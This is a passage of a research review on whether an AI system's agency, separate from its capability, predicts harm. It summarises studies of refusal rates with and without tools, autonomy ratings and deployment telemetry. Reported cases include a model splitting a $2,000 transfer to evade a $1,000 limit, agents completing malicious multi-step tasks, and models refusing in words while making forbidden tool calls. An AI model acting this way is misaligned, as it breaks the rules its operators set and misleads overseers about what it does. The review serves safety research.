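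Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which comparing behaviour with the best possible behaviour gives absurd results. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one looking for cheese, so an observer might conclude that the wandering mouse is pursuing cheese perfectly. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' correction for capability could in theory deal with such cases. In this maze, the best achievable return equals the random return, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

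They are more pessimistic about settings with several agents. If the refund model has to bargain with an agent acting for the customer, its best possible result depends on how the other agent would respond, which depends on what that agent predicts the refund model will do. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection limits where researchers can use the ratio, but it doesn't undermine the results with blocks, where the model acts alone and the goal is in the prompt.

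The block experiments also contain nothing for a model to harm. Everitt and colleagues worry that excessive goal-directedness might lead a system to use unethical or unsafe means, and they note that many ethical principles limit the methods people may use to pursue a goal. But no method of measuring or stacking blocks is off limits, so a high score only shows diligence. The experiments don't test whether diligent models are also more willing to break rules.

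### Mistakes that follow from mistaken beliefs

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, address the same problem by looking inside the model. They treat capability as a confounder, because a system that keeps failing may not be pursuing the goal, or may be pursuing it badly. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved one step at a time through mazes shown to it in full as text.

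A smaller share of the model's moves were optimal as the mazes got harder. The share fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide, and from 100% with no obstacles to 66.6% in the mazes with the most walls. An observer could not tell from these figures alone whether the model was less committed to reaching the goal in the harder mazes or just less able to find the optimal moves.

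Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the large model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and tended to blur the positions of the goal and the agent. They then compared each of the large model's moves with the best move on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. In these cases the model seems to have acted sensibly on a mistaken picture of the maze, much as a refund model might pay an invalid claim because it misread the date on a receipt.

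That average covers results from 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in mazes with few. Some of the matches must be luck, because the model has only four moves to choose from. If the model was acting on the reconstructed maps, they should also predict its behaviour better than the real maze does, but overall they predicted it slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. The maps did better when the analysis allowed for several candidate positions, though this also makes it easier for any given move to count as good. Simple changes to the model's internal activity did not reliably change its moves, so Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the decoded beliefs cause the behaviour.

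In some of their simpler tests, Arghal and colleagues found a tendency that a lack of ability doesn't easily explain. In mazes where the model needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The detours did little damage here, but someone who looked only at the model's success rate would hardly notice its attraction to keys.

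The two studies correct for capability differently. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a model did as well as its skills allow, while Arghal and colleagues ask whether it did as well as its beliefs allow. Both found failures that someone looking only at a performance score would have misread, and neither study has connected its results to harm.

### Reading autonomy from the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) avoid measuring capability by not running the agent. They inspect the software that connects a language model to its tools and users, and rate that software on five attributes. Their method covers applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for creating language-model agents.

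| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | An isolated container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of interactions | A flexible sequence with a limit on its length | No set limit |
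| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Many of the ratings correspond to settings in the code. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, has the options "always," "terminate" and "never." Three researchers rated ten applications this way and found that eight could run any code and seven had agents that worked without consulting the user. But all ten kept at least some record of what their agents did.

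The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed least about actions, at 0.30, because developers often add custom tools that are hard to assess from the code. This is a serious weakness for forecasting harm, since the damage an agent can do depends largely on the actions open to it. Human involvement was also harder to judge than the settings suggest, because an application may have one agent that talks to the user while several others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and conclude that it might depend on which actions need approval.

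The ratings are independent of capability by design. If a developer swapped in a much stronger language model and changed no other code, the application would get the same rating. A forecaster could therefore add the ratings to a capability score without measuring the same thing twice. But nearly everything in the table is a tool, a permission or a form of oversight, and a critic will recognise these as the deployment setting. Cihon and colleagues deliberately leave aside the broader idea of agency that Chan and colleagues proposed, and do not rate how specific an agent's goals are. Their method also shows what developers permit, which may differ from how much autonomy people give agents in everyday use.

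### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

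Researchers often use task length as a sign of agency. Cihon and colleagues' survey of autonomy scales includes METR's earlier task lengths, which range from a few minutes to a month. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) suggests that the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete could serve as a proxy for the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

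However, METR's calculation closely resembles the formula from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues started from, with task length as the difficulty and the horizon as the model's ability. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the horizon reflects what a model achieved but doesn't compare it to what the model could have achieved. A model may fail a long task because it lacks the knowledge, plans badly or stops checking its work, and each of these shortens the horizon.

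A simplified calculation shows how far the horizon can move without any change in agency. Suppose a task consists of equal steps, and the model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, its chance of finishing falls to half after about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that takes about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A longer horizon alone doesn't show whether the model makes fewer errors because it knows more about programming, which is a capability, or because it now runs the tests it used to skip, which is goal-directedness.

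METR's measure also leaves out other parts of agency. The models it tests work alone on tasks with clear criteria for success, so the results don't show how a model would interpret a vague instruction, or how much difference requiring human approval would make.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that. The horizon is therefore least informative about the most capable models. Where it is reliable, forecasters should treat it as a measure of capability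 and use other evidence to assess agency.

The same confusion affects many other tests. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, even though Feng and colleagues have argued that developers can set autonomy independently of capability. Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, one of the newer methods Lassiter and Bent describe, rates systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. To get the top rating for foresight, a system must reliably forecast the outcomes of several courses of action, which is an ability. Volition concerns whether the system starts plans on its own initiative, which is closer to a propensity. Adding up the five ratings would therefore mix ability with propensity.

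### One scale or a profile?

It might not be possible to rank systems by agency even with good measures of each of its parts. Among the applications Cihon and colleagues rated, GPT-Academic can run any code, has access to the host machine and has no set limit on its interactions, but it always consults its user. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has only ready-made tools, runs inside a protected container and has a limit on its interactions. Which is more autonomous depends on how much weight human involvement gets relative to the other factors.

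Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare very different systems by rating each from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so the same degree of control counts for more on a road than in a simulated game. Goal complexity rises as a system handles more subgoals that it must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which a system works well.

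| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores at least as high as AlphaGo on every dimension and higher on three, so it is more agentic on any reasonable weighting. But AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 and less of everything else, and Waymo's car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. In three of the six possible pairs, neither system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

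A weighted total would rank the car and Claude, but the ranking would depend on the weights. If all four dimensions count equally, the car scores 14 and Claude scores 13. If generality counts three times as much as each of the others, Claude scores 19 and the car scores 18. The car scores higher only if the weights for autonomy and efficacy add up to more than the weight for generality.

Defending a particular set of weights would require showing that steps on different dimensions are comparable. The levels only rank systems, so moving from 3 to 4 in autonomy may be a much bigger change than moving from 3 to 4 in generality. The weights would also have to reflect how much each dimension contributes to harm, which varies by harm. A self-driving car's range of other skills has little to do with whether it hits a pedestrian, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect generality to matter much more for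 effects that spread across sectors, such as worker displacement.

Adding the dimensions together may be wrong, because the danger from one may depend on the others, as in Bengio and colleagues' three conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel oppose full autonomy unless a system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

A profile also helps with the first test because a forecaster can remove the ratings that mostly reflect capability. Goal complexity and generality, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define them, mostly describe what a system is able to do, so adding the total of all four ratings to a capability score would count capability twice. With a profile, the forecaster can leave those two out and check whether autonomy and efficacy improve the prediction, although efficacy also depends partly on capability. They would still need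 to add goal-directedness in Everitt and colleagues' sense, which none of the four dimensions covers, since a model can be capable of pursuing a complex goal and still stop after measuring each block once.

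## Does the same model do more harm when it is given more agency?

A researcher could turn the refund example into an experiment by sending the same thousand complaints to the same model twice and counting the wrong payments each time. In one run, a clerk would approve each refund, and in the other, the model would be connected directly to the payment system. Because the model stays the same, a difference would show that capability scores are not enough to forecast harm, though a critic could still attribute the difference to the deployment setting.

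The count could rise in two ways. Roughly,

Harm = cases × rate of bad decisions × share of bad decisions that take effect × loss from each

Removing the clerk increases the share of the model's bad decisions that take effect. If the model wrongly approves 40 of the 1,000 complaints and the clerk catches 30 of those, the shop makes 10 wrong payments with the clerk and 40 without. That effect is clear without an experiment, but whether a model also makes more bad decisions once it can act on them is less obvious. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing the same model with and without tools.

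### A payment tool and a $1,000 limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran such a comparison in a simulated bank. They told two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a larger payment to get around the limit. Each model received 250 requests under each of three conditions, for 1,500 runs in all. In the text-only condition, the model could only reply. In the other two, it had a tool for making transfers, and the bank let forbidden transfers through in one condition and blocked them in the other.

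The requests resembled ordinary business and came in five types. The table shows how often the models broke the rules. Violations include both attempted and completed transfers when the models had tools, and advice that went against the policy when they responded in text.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | 0% |
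| Ambiguity (calls the transfer an internal adjustment) | 85% | 76% | 0% |
| Complexity (requires arithmetic first) | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Authority (claims an administrative override) | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Utility (describes an emergency) | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama gave no rule-breaking advice in text. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With tools, it said it would make two transactions and sent $1,000 twice. It split the transfer even though it evidently had the information needed to apply the limit.

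A model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so its rate of operational violations is zero by design. Yu, Carroll and Bentley acknowledge this in their results, but in their discussion they still treat the rise from 0% to 85% as evidence about the model. They can only compare bad advice with bad payments, which are different acts. They also claim in the abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, although Mistral broke the rules in 18% of its text answers to two types of request. In the emergency scenarios, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

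The paper's claim about guardrails has a similar problem. For Llama's complexity requests, it reports an attempt rate of 82% when the bank blocked forbidden transfers and a completion rate of 41% when the bank allowed them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley infer that guardrails were hiding about half of the unsafe behaviour. But the lower rate comes from the condition without a guardrail, so a guardrail cannot explain it. More likely, the two rates use different denominators. The stated sample of 100 matches 50 blocked and 50 unblocked runs combined. If Llama broke the rule in 41 of the 50 unblocked runs, that is 82% of those runs but 41% of all 100. On this reading, the model misbehaved equally often in both conditions.

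The worked example also seems inconsistent with the design. When the bank blocked forbidden transfers, the model tried to send $2,000 at once instead of splitting the payment. But the two conditions were identical until the first transfer, and the researchers had turned off random sampling, so the model's first transfer should have been the same in both.

Some of the violations may be mistakes. The complexity requests test arithmetic, so a model can exceed the limit by adding up an invoice wrongly. Mistral's 0% violation rate at baseline is also ambiguous. The paper gives no success rate for permitted transfers, so the 0% could mean that Mistral rarely managed to use the tool.

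Llama's violation rate still rose from zero in text to 63% with tools on requests that applied no special pressure. That gap is large enough to be decent evidence that tools changed one model's decisions in one task, though both models are now old and much weaker than current ones. The wording of the request mattered as much as the tools did, since Llama's rate with tools ranged from 12% to 85% across different wordings.

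A better control would have the text-only model fill in the same transfer form and pass it to a clerk. Researchers could then count the same act in both conditions.

### Agents that search before they answer

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) avoided the mismatch by scoring written answers in every condition. They tested models with no tools, with a Wikipedia search and with a search of the open web, and let each agent decide whether to search. Their main experiments covered four small open models and GPT-4o mini. Two of the four test sets, XSTest and SafeArena, contained harmful requests, and the other two contained questions that invite stereotypes. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with human ones.

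Refusals fell in nearly every comparison. Llama 3.2, for example, refused 82% of SafeArena's requests without tools, 65% with Wikipedia and about 61% with the open web. GPT-4o mini refused 75% without tools, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the open web, depending on the software.

The same paper has the best evidence on whether the effect holds when capability changes. The researchers tested four sizes of Google's Gemma model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each entry below gives the model's refusal rate without tools, then its rate as a Wikipedia agent.

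| Gemma size | XSTest | SafeArena | Average of all four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 99% → 68% | 82% → 24% | 91% → 45% |
| 4B | 99% → 78% | 90% → 59% | 95% → 65% |
| 12B | 99% → 87% | 92% → 57% | 95% → 68% |
| 27B | 100% → 94% | 91% → 70% | 95% → 78% |

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues emphasise that the gap persists at every model size, but it also shrinks, from about 46 points on average in the smallest model to 17 in the largest. Without tools, the four models are almost indistinguishable, so testing them only as chatbots would have missed both the gap and the improvement.

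However, refusal rates don't directly measure harm. On XSTest, the 27B agent's answers scored 4.89 out of 5 for safety, only slightly below the 5.00 scored without tools. The stereotype questions are also a doubtful measure of harm. One asks whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and an agent that looks up the employment figures and reports them counts as not refusing.

There is only weak evidence that harm grows with the degree of agency, as an agent takes more steps or has more tools. Llama 3.2 refused noticeably less often after a single search that returned one document, but letting it search four times and read up to ten documents each time made little further difference. In another comparison, an agent with web search refused 88% of XSTest's harmful requests, and one that also had email, file management, planning and the ability to run code refused 85%. The agent with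 more tools got the better safety score, 4.91 against 4.72. OpenAI's Operator did worse than both, but it is a separate commercial product, so the difference may come from its underlying model.

The effect also seems to be limited to harmful requests. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama 3.2 scored 4.39 for safety without tools and 4.45 with web search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These experiments therefore mostly test misuse, in which an agent goes along with a harmful user. They provide little evidence on whether agency makes a model more likely to do harm when the user means well.

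### The search or the page?

An agent that looks something up takes an action, but it also puts new text in front of the model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the two. They used 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages, and kept a stored copy of each page so that every model saw the same content. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages for eight open models were:

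| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with a relevant page pasted in | 2.47 |
| The request with an instruction to fetch that page | 2.66 |
| An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in a second message | 2.44 |
| The request with an instruction to fetch an irrelevant page | 1.72 |

Fetching a relevant page raised the score by 0.86, and pasting in the same page raised it by 0.67, so nearly four fifths of the increase appeared without any tool use. In three of the eight models, pasting the page led to slightly more harm than fetching it. The results with the irrelevant page rule out the explanation that tool use alone undoes a model's safety training.

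Pages with nothing dangerous in them also raised the average, and even those that argued against the harmful behaviour raised it to 2.25. The answers often included harmful details that were not on the page. Nawal and colleagues think that reading about a subject brings out information the model already has about it.

The remaining increase seems to involve action. When the model fetched the page for an innocent instruction and received the harmful request afterwards, it scored 0.22 lower than when it fetched the page for the harmful request itself. The researchers call this a commitment bias, meaning that once the model has started to carry out a request, it becomes less likely to refuse. Extra conversation turns explained only about a third of the difference.

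Agency may therefore account for only a small part of the fall in refusals in the Wikipedia results. An agent with a search tool has more affordances than a chatbot, but pasting an encyclopedia article into a chatbot has much of the same effect, and nobody would say that this makes the chatbot more agentic. The finding that one document caused most of the effect fits this interpretation.

### Malicious tasks that need several steps

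Searching also leaves a person to read the answer and decide what to do with it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to direct impact. It has 110 explicitly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, for agents with simulated tools for searching, emailing and posting. Each task takes at least two different tools, and an agent gets credit for the parts it completes.

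Several leading models of the time complied with many harmful requests even when no one tried to trick them. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of direct requests, GPT-4o mini 22.0%, and GPT-4o 48.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. Capability affected how well models did the tasks they did not refuse. GPT-4o scored 90.1% on those tasks, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.7%.

To compare each model with itself, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks so that a single written answer would do.

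| Model | Refusals, chat version | Refusals, agent version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% |

All four models refused less often as agents than in chat. The gap looks much smaller for the Claude models when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 4.5% of the chat requests and 11.4% of the agent tasks, about two and a half times the rate, while GPT-4o's compliance did not quite double. The difference in points helps a developer estimate how many more harmful requests will get through, and the ratio shows how far chat tests understate the problem.

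The comparison covered at most 76 tasks, so a seven-point gap is only a handful of tasks. The two versions are also similar but not identical. Writing a threatening message and sending one are different requests, and a model might reasonably treat them differently, though ideally it would be more careful about sending. Researchers have also found that chat models are more likely to carry out harmful requests when they control a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over to agents built on it.

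### Did safety training cover only chat?

Developers teach models to refuse mainly by training them on conversations, where refusing means writing a sentence such as "I can't help with that." For an agent, refusing also means not using the tool. A model could learn to write the sentence without learning to withhold the action. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap they found. If they are right, agents misbehave more because developers trained them to refuse in conversation rather than in tool use, and the problem should fade as training covers both.

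If this account is right, models should sometimes refuse in words and act anyway. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields and found that all of them sometimes did this, refusing in text while attempting a forbidden tool call. There were still 219 such cases when the instructions stressed safety.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same split in smaller open models. They gave seven models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address to consult. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls to fetch the page. Fetching a page and then declining to use it does little damage, but it would be more serious if a model handling refunds paid one and then explained why it couldn't.

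The same study tested whether training models to refuse in writing also affects their harmful tool use. The researchers trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none of which involved tool use. They then counted how often the model called the tool for a separate set of harmful requests. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, and all three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four models gave no clean result because two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one began to repeat its tool calls and one lost some of its normal tool use. The researchers trained each model only once, so a repeat might give different results.

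These results support part of the training-gap explanation. In three models, brief training greatly reduced harmful tool use while the tool and its permissions stayed the same, so access alone does not cause misuse. But the training consisted entirely of chat, which under that explanation should not carry over to tool use. Hermes 3 and Mistral Nemo, which improved the most, had also called the tool most often for harmful requests before the training. They may have had too little refusal training of any kind.

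The instructions that turn a model into an agent are another possible cause. *AgentHarm*'s standard prompt told models to call all necessary tools and not to ask follow-up questions, which may have discouraged them from refusing. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. Cartagena and Teixeira found that rewording the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) changed tool-call safety by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues got mixed results from a similar reminder. It raised one Llama web agent's refusal rate on SafeArena from 61% to 82%, the same as without tools, but raised a Mistral agent's only from 47% to 67%, compared with 86% without tools.

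So the evidence suggests that models make more bad decisions with tools because of their training and instructions rather than agency itself. If tool use alone were responsible, we would not expect the gap to vary so much with the model's size, its training or a sentence in its prompt. But the agency-based account is still right that a bad decision does more damage when it takes effect without a human checking it first, however well or badly the developer trained the model.

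For forecasting, the existence of the gap matters more than its cause. A forecaster who knows only how often a model refuses in chat will underestimate how often it misbehaves as an agent, so it helps to know whether the model will be used as a chatbot or an agent. But if the forecaster has already measured the model's refusals with the relevant tools, a separate rating for agency may add nothing.

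### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

Larger and better-trained models tend to show smaller effects. Besides the Gemma results, Nawal and colleagues' web-page experiment tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Fetching a relevant page raised the harmfulness score by 1.28 in the 3B model, 1.48 in the 7B, 1.39 in the 14B and 0.72 in the 32B. Fetching a page that opposed the harmful behaviour raised the score by less than 0.1 in three closed models, GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.45 in the open models. Two other closed models, both versions of Gemini, were closer to the open ones, at 0.39 and 0.61.

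These comparisons all suggest that models improve with scale or better training, but they don't show a trend over time. The six models in *Mind the GAP* still attempted forbidden calls in early 2026. That study compared the text and actions of models that had tools, so it can't show how much safer they would have been without them. In October 2026, *Before Retrieval Begins* reported that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 used the tool for between 21% and 44% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. These models clearly distinguish between the two, but they still act on many harmful requests, and they are already behind the best models on sale.

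None of these experiments tested this year's flagship models on identical requests with and without tools, so we don't know whether the gap has closed in those models. Developers could answer this by running the test on each new model and publishing the refusal rates for both settings in its system card, the safety report released with the model.

### Crossing models with levels of agency

The Gemma experiment is a small version of the study needed for the first test, because it varies both the size of the model and its access to tools. Its results allow a rough estimate of how well size alone predicts refusals. Averaged over the four test sets, the 1B model refused 91% of requests without tools and 45% as an agent. A forecaster who knew only the model's size would do best to guess the midpoint, 68%, and would be wrong by 23 points in both cases. Across all four sizes, the average error is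 15 points.

If the forecaster also knows whether the model has the search tool, they can raise each guess by 15 points when it doesn't and lower it by 15 points when it does. The average error then falls to 4 points. A forecaster who knows about the tool but not the model's size has an average error of about 5 points. So in this experiment, whether the model had the tool predicted refusals much better than its size did.

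This does add predictive power, but only of a limited kind. The forecasts were tested on the same data used to make them, all the models come from one family, and the outcome measured is refusals. The only added information is whether the model had a search tool, which a critic will call a deployment setting. The experiment with pasted pages also showed that much of the effect may come from what the agent read.

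A stronger study would use a dozen or more models from several developers, with a wide range of capability, and put each one through every combination of a few changes in agency. For the refund model, these could be:

- a clerk approves each payment, or the payment goes straight through;
- the instructions spell out the refund rules, or only ask the model to settle complaints fairly;
- the model handles one complaint at a time, or manages a month's complaints within a budget.

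*Before Retrieval Begins* used the same layout for the wording of requests, varying the topic, the requested action and the level of detail in all eight combinations. This let the researchers separate the three effects, which they could not have done by changing everything at once. On average, changing the action moved the rate of tool use by 19 points, while changing the topic moved it by 8 and changing the level of detail moved it by 7.

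The model would fill in the same payment form in every arrangement, whether a clerk or the bank received it. Researchers could then count bad decisions separately from wrong payments, which Yu, Carroll and Bentley's text-only condition did not allow. They would also need to include valid claims, since a model that never pays anyone makes no wrong payments. They should also score cases where the model does not use its tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, which made it look very safe by that measure. But it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly from memory.

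A simple statistical model of the results would be

log-odds of a bad decision = a + b·C + d·G + e·C·G

where C is the model's capability on a separate test and G is its level of agency. If d and e are both zero, agency adds nothing to a forecast of bad decisions. The last term allows the effect of agency to depend on capability. The Gemma results suggest that e is negative, with tools making less difference to larger models. If it were positive, the most capable models would be the ones to worry about most. Since agency has several parts, researchers should estimate d and e for each of the three changes before trying to combine them into one score.

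The best test of the equation is how well it predicts results for models that were not used to fit it. One forecast would use capability alone, a second would add the deployment setting, and a third would also add goal-directedness, measured separately as the share of its ability that each model uses. If adding the setting improves the forecast but adding goal-directedness does not improve it further, the critic who reduces agency to capability and setting is right, at least for these tasks. If goal-directedness does improve it further, the critic's account is incomplete.

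The same study could test the training-gap explanation. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing models given equal amounts of training to refuse in text, to withhold tool calls, or to do both. Researchers could test these versions of one model in all eight arrangements. If the versions trained to withhold tool calls made no more bad decisions without the clerk than with the clerk, the training gap would account for the harm from the extra bad decisions. The shop would still lose more money without the clerk, unless the model had stopped making bad decisions altogether or the clerk had never caught any.

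## What do real deployments and incidents show?

Experiments can vary a model's agency while keeping the model the same, but most of them count refusals in invented tasks. Records of real use cover a much wider range of work, but nobody controls which model does each job or who monitors it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the broad claim that risks to people increase as people give an AI agent more control. They defend it with a five-level scale based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks tools and fills in their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and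 colleagues oppose only the fifth level.

To reach their view, they collected statements about what agents are and what good or harm agents do from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. From these they drew up a list of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and reasoned about what would happen to each as autonomy increased. They conclude that more autonomy increases risk for nine of the values, and they expect it to bring both risks and benefits for the other five, which include efficiency and equity.

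This is a sensible way to decide what to look for, but it doesn't measure harm. Mitchell and colleagues did not count the privacy breaches at each level of autonomy, or the systems that ran without one. Some of their ratings are also loosely justified. They rate the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explain only that systems at every level carry those risks. They also give the example of an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to. A critic would answer that the danger comes from the access, since a badly written script with the same access could do the same.

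Their argument about security is more specific. At the lower four levels, developers control all the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes its own code and can open security holes that its developers never considered. If they are right, risk should jump at the top level, not just rise steadily.

### A million actions, scored for risk and autonomy

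Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running some code or sending a message. Claude itself rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm could follow if the action went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

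These are some of the clusters that scored high on one scale or both:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding key-stealing backdoors in ordinary-looking code | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
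| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The backdoors and the routine system checks have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores. An agent that moves chemicals on explicit instructions has a higher risk score than one that trades currency on its own. A forecaster who knew only the autonomy scores would badly misjudge the risk in these cases. The risk depends more on what the agent handles, which is part of the deployment setting, than on its autonomy.

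These clusters come from the extremes, so they can't show how strongly risk and autonomy are correlated across the whole sample. When Anthropic plotted all the clusters, only a few scored high on both. Most actions carried little risk, while autonomy varied widely. Agents sorting customer service requests, a task similar to the refund model's, scored above 6 for autonomy.

About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

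These figures describe potential harm rather than actual harm. An action with a risk score of 6 may have caused no loss, and a low-risk action may have caused one that Claude had no way to see. At best, the study can therefore test whether autonomy correlates with exposure to harm, but not whether it predicts harm itself.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe. And since the same model gave both scores from the same text, a single misreading could distort both. For example,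 Claude may rate an agent that seems suspicious as both riskier and more independent.

Many of the most alarming actions were probably not real. Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it can't tell whether the currency trades went through. Rare dangers may be missing, because the analysis drops any cluster with too few customers or too few distinct calls. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. Software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, made up nearly half of the sample.

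### Longer runs without new models

To study autonomy more closely, Anthropic looked at Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. It measured how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these runs last less than about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed between late September 2025 and early January 2026. But over the same period, the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

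The length of time people let Claude work rose fairly smoothly across model releases. A model's capability changes when its developer releases a new version, so if capability alone decided how long people let Claude work, that time should have jumped at each release and stayed flat in between. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, while the product around the model also improved.

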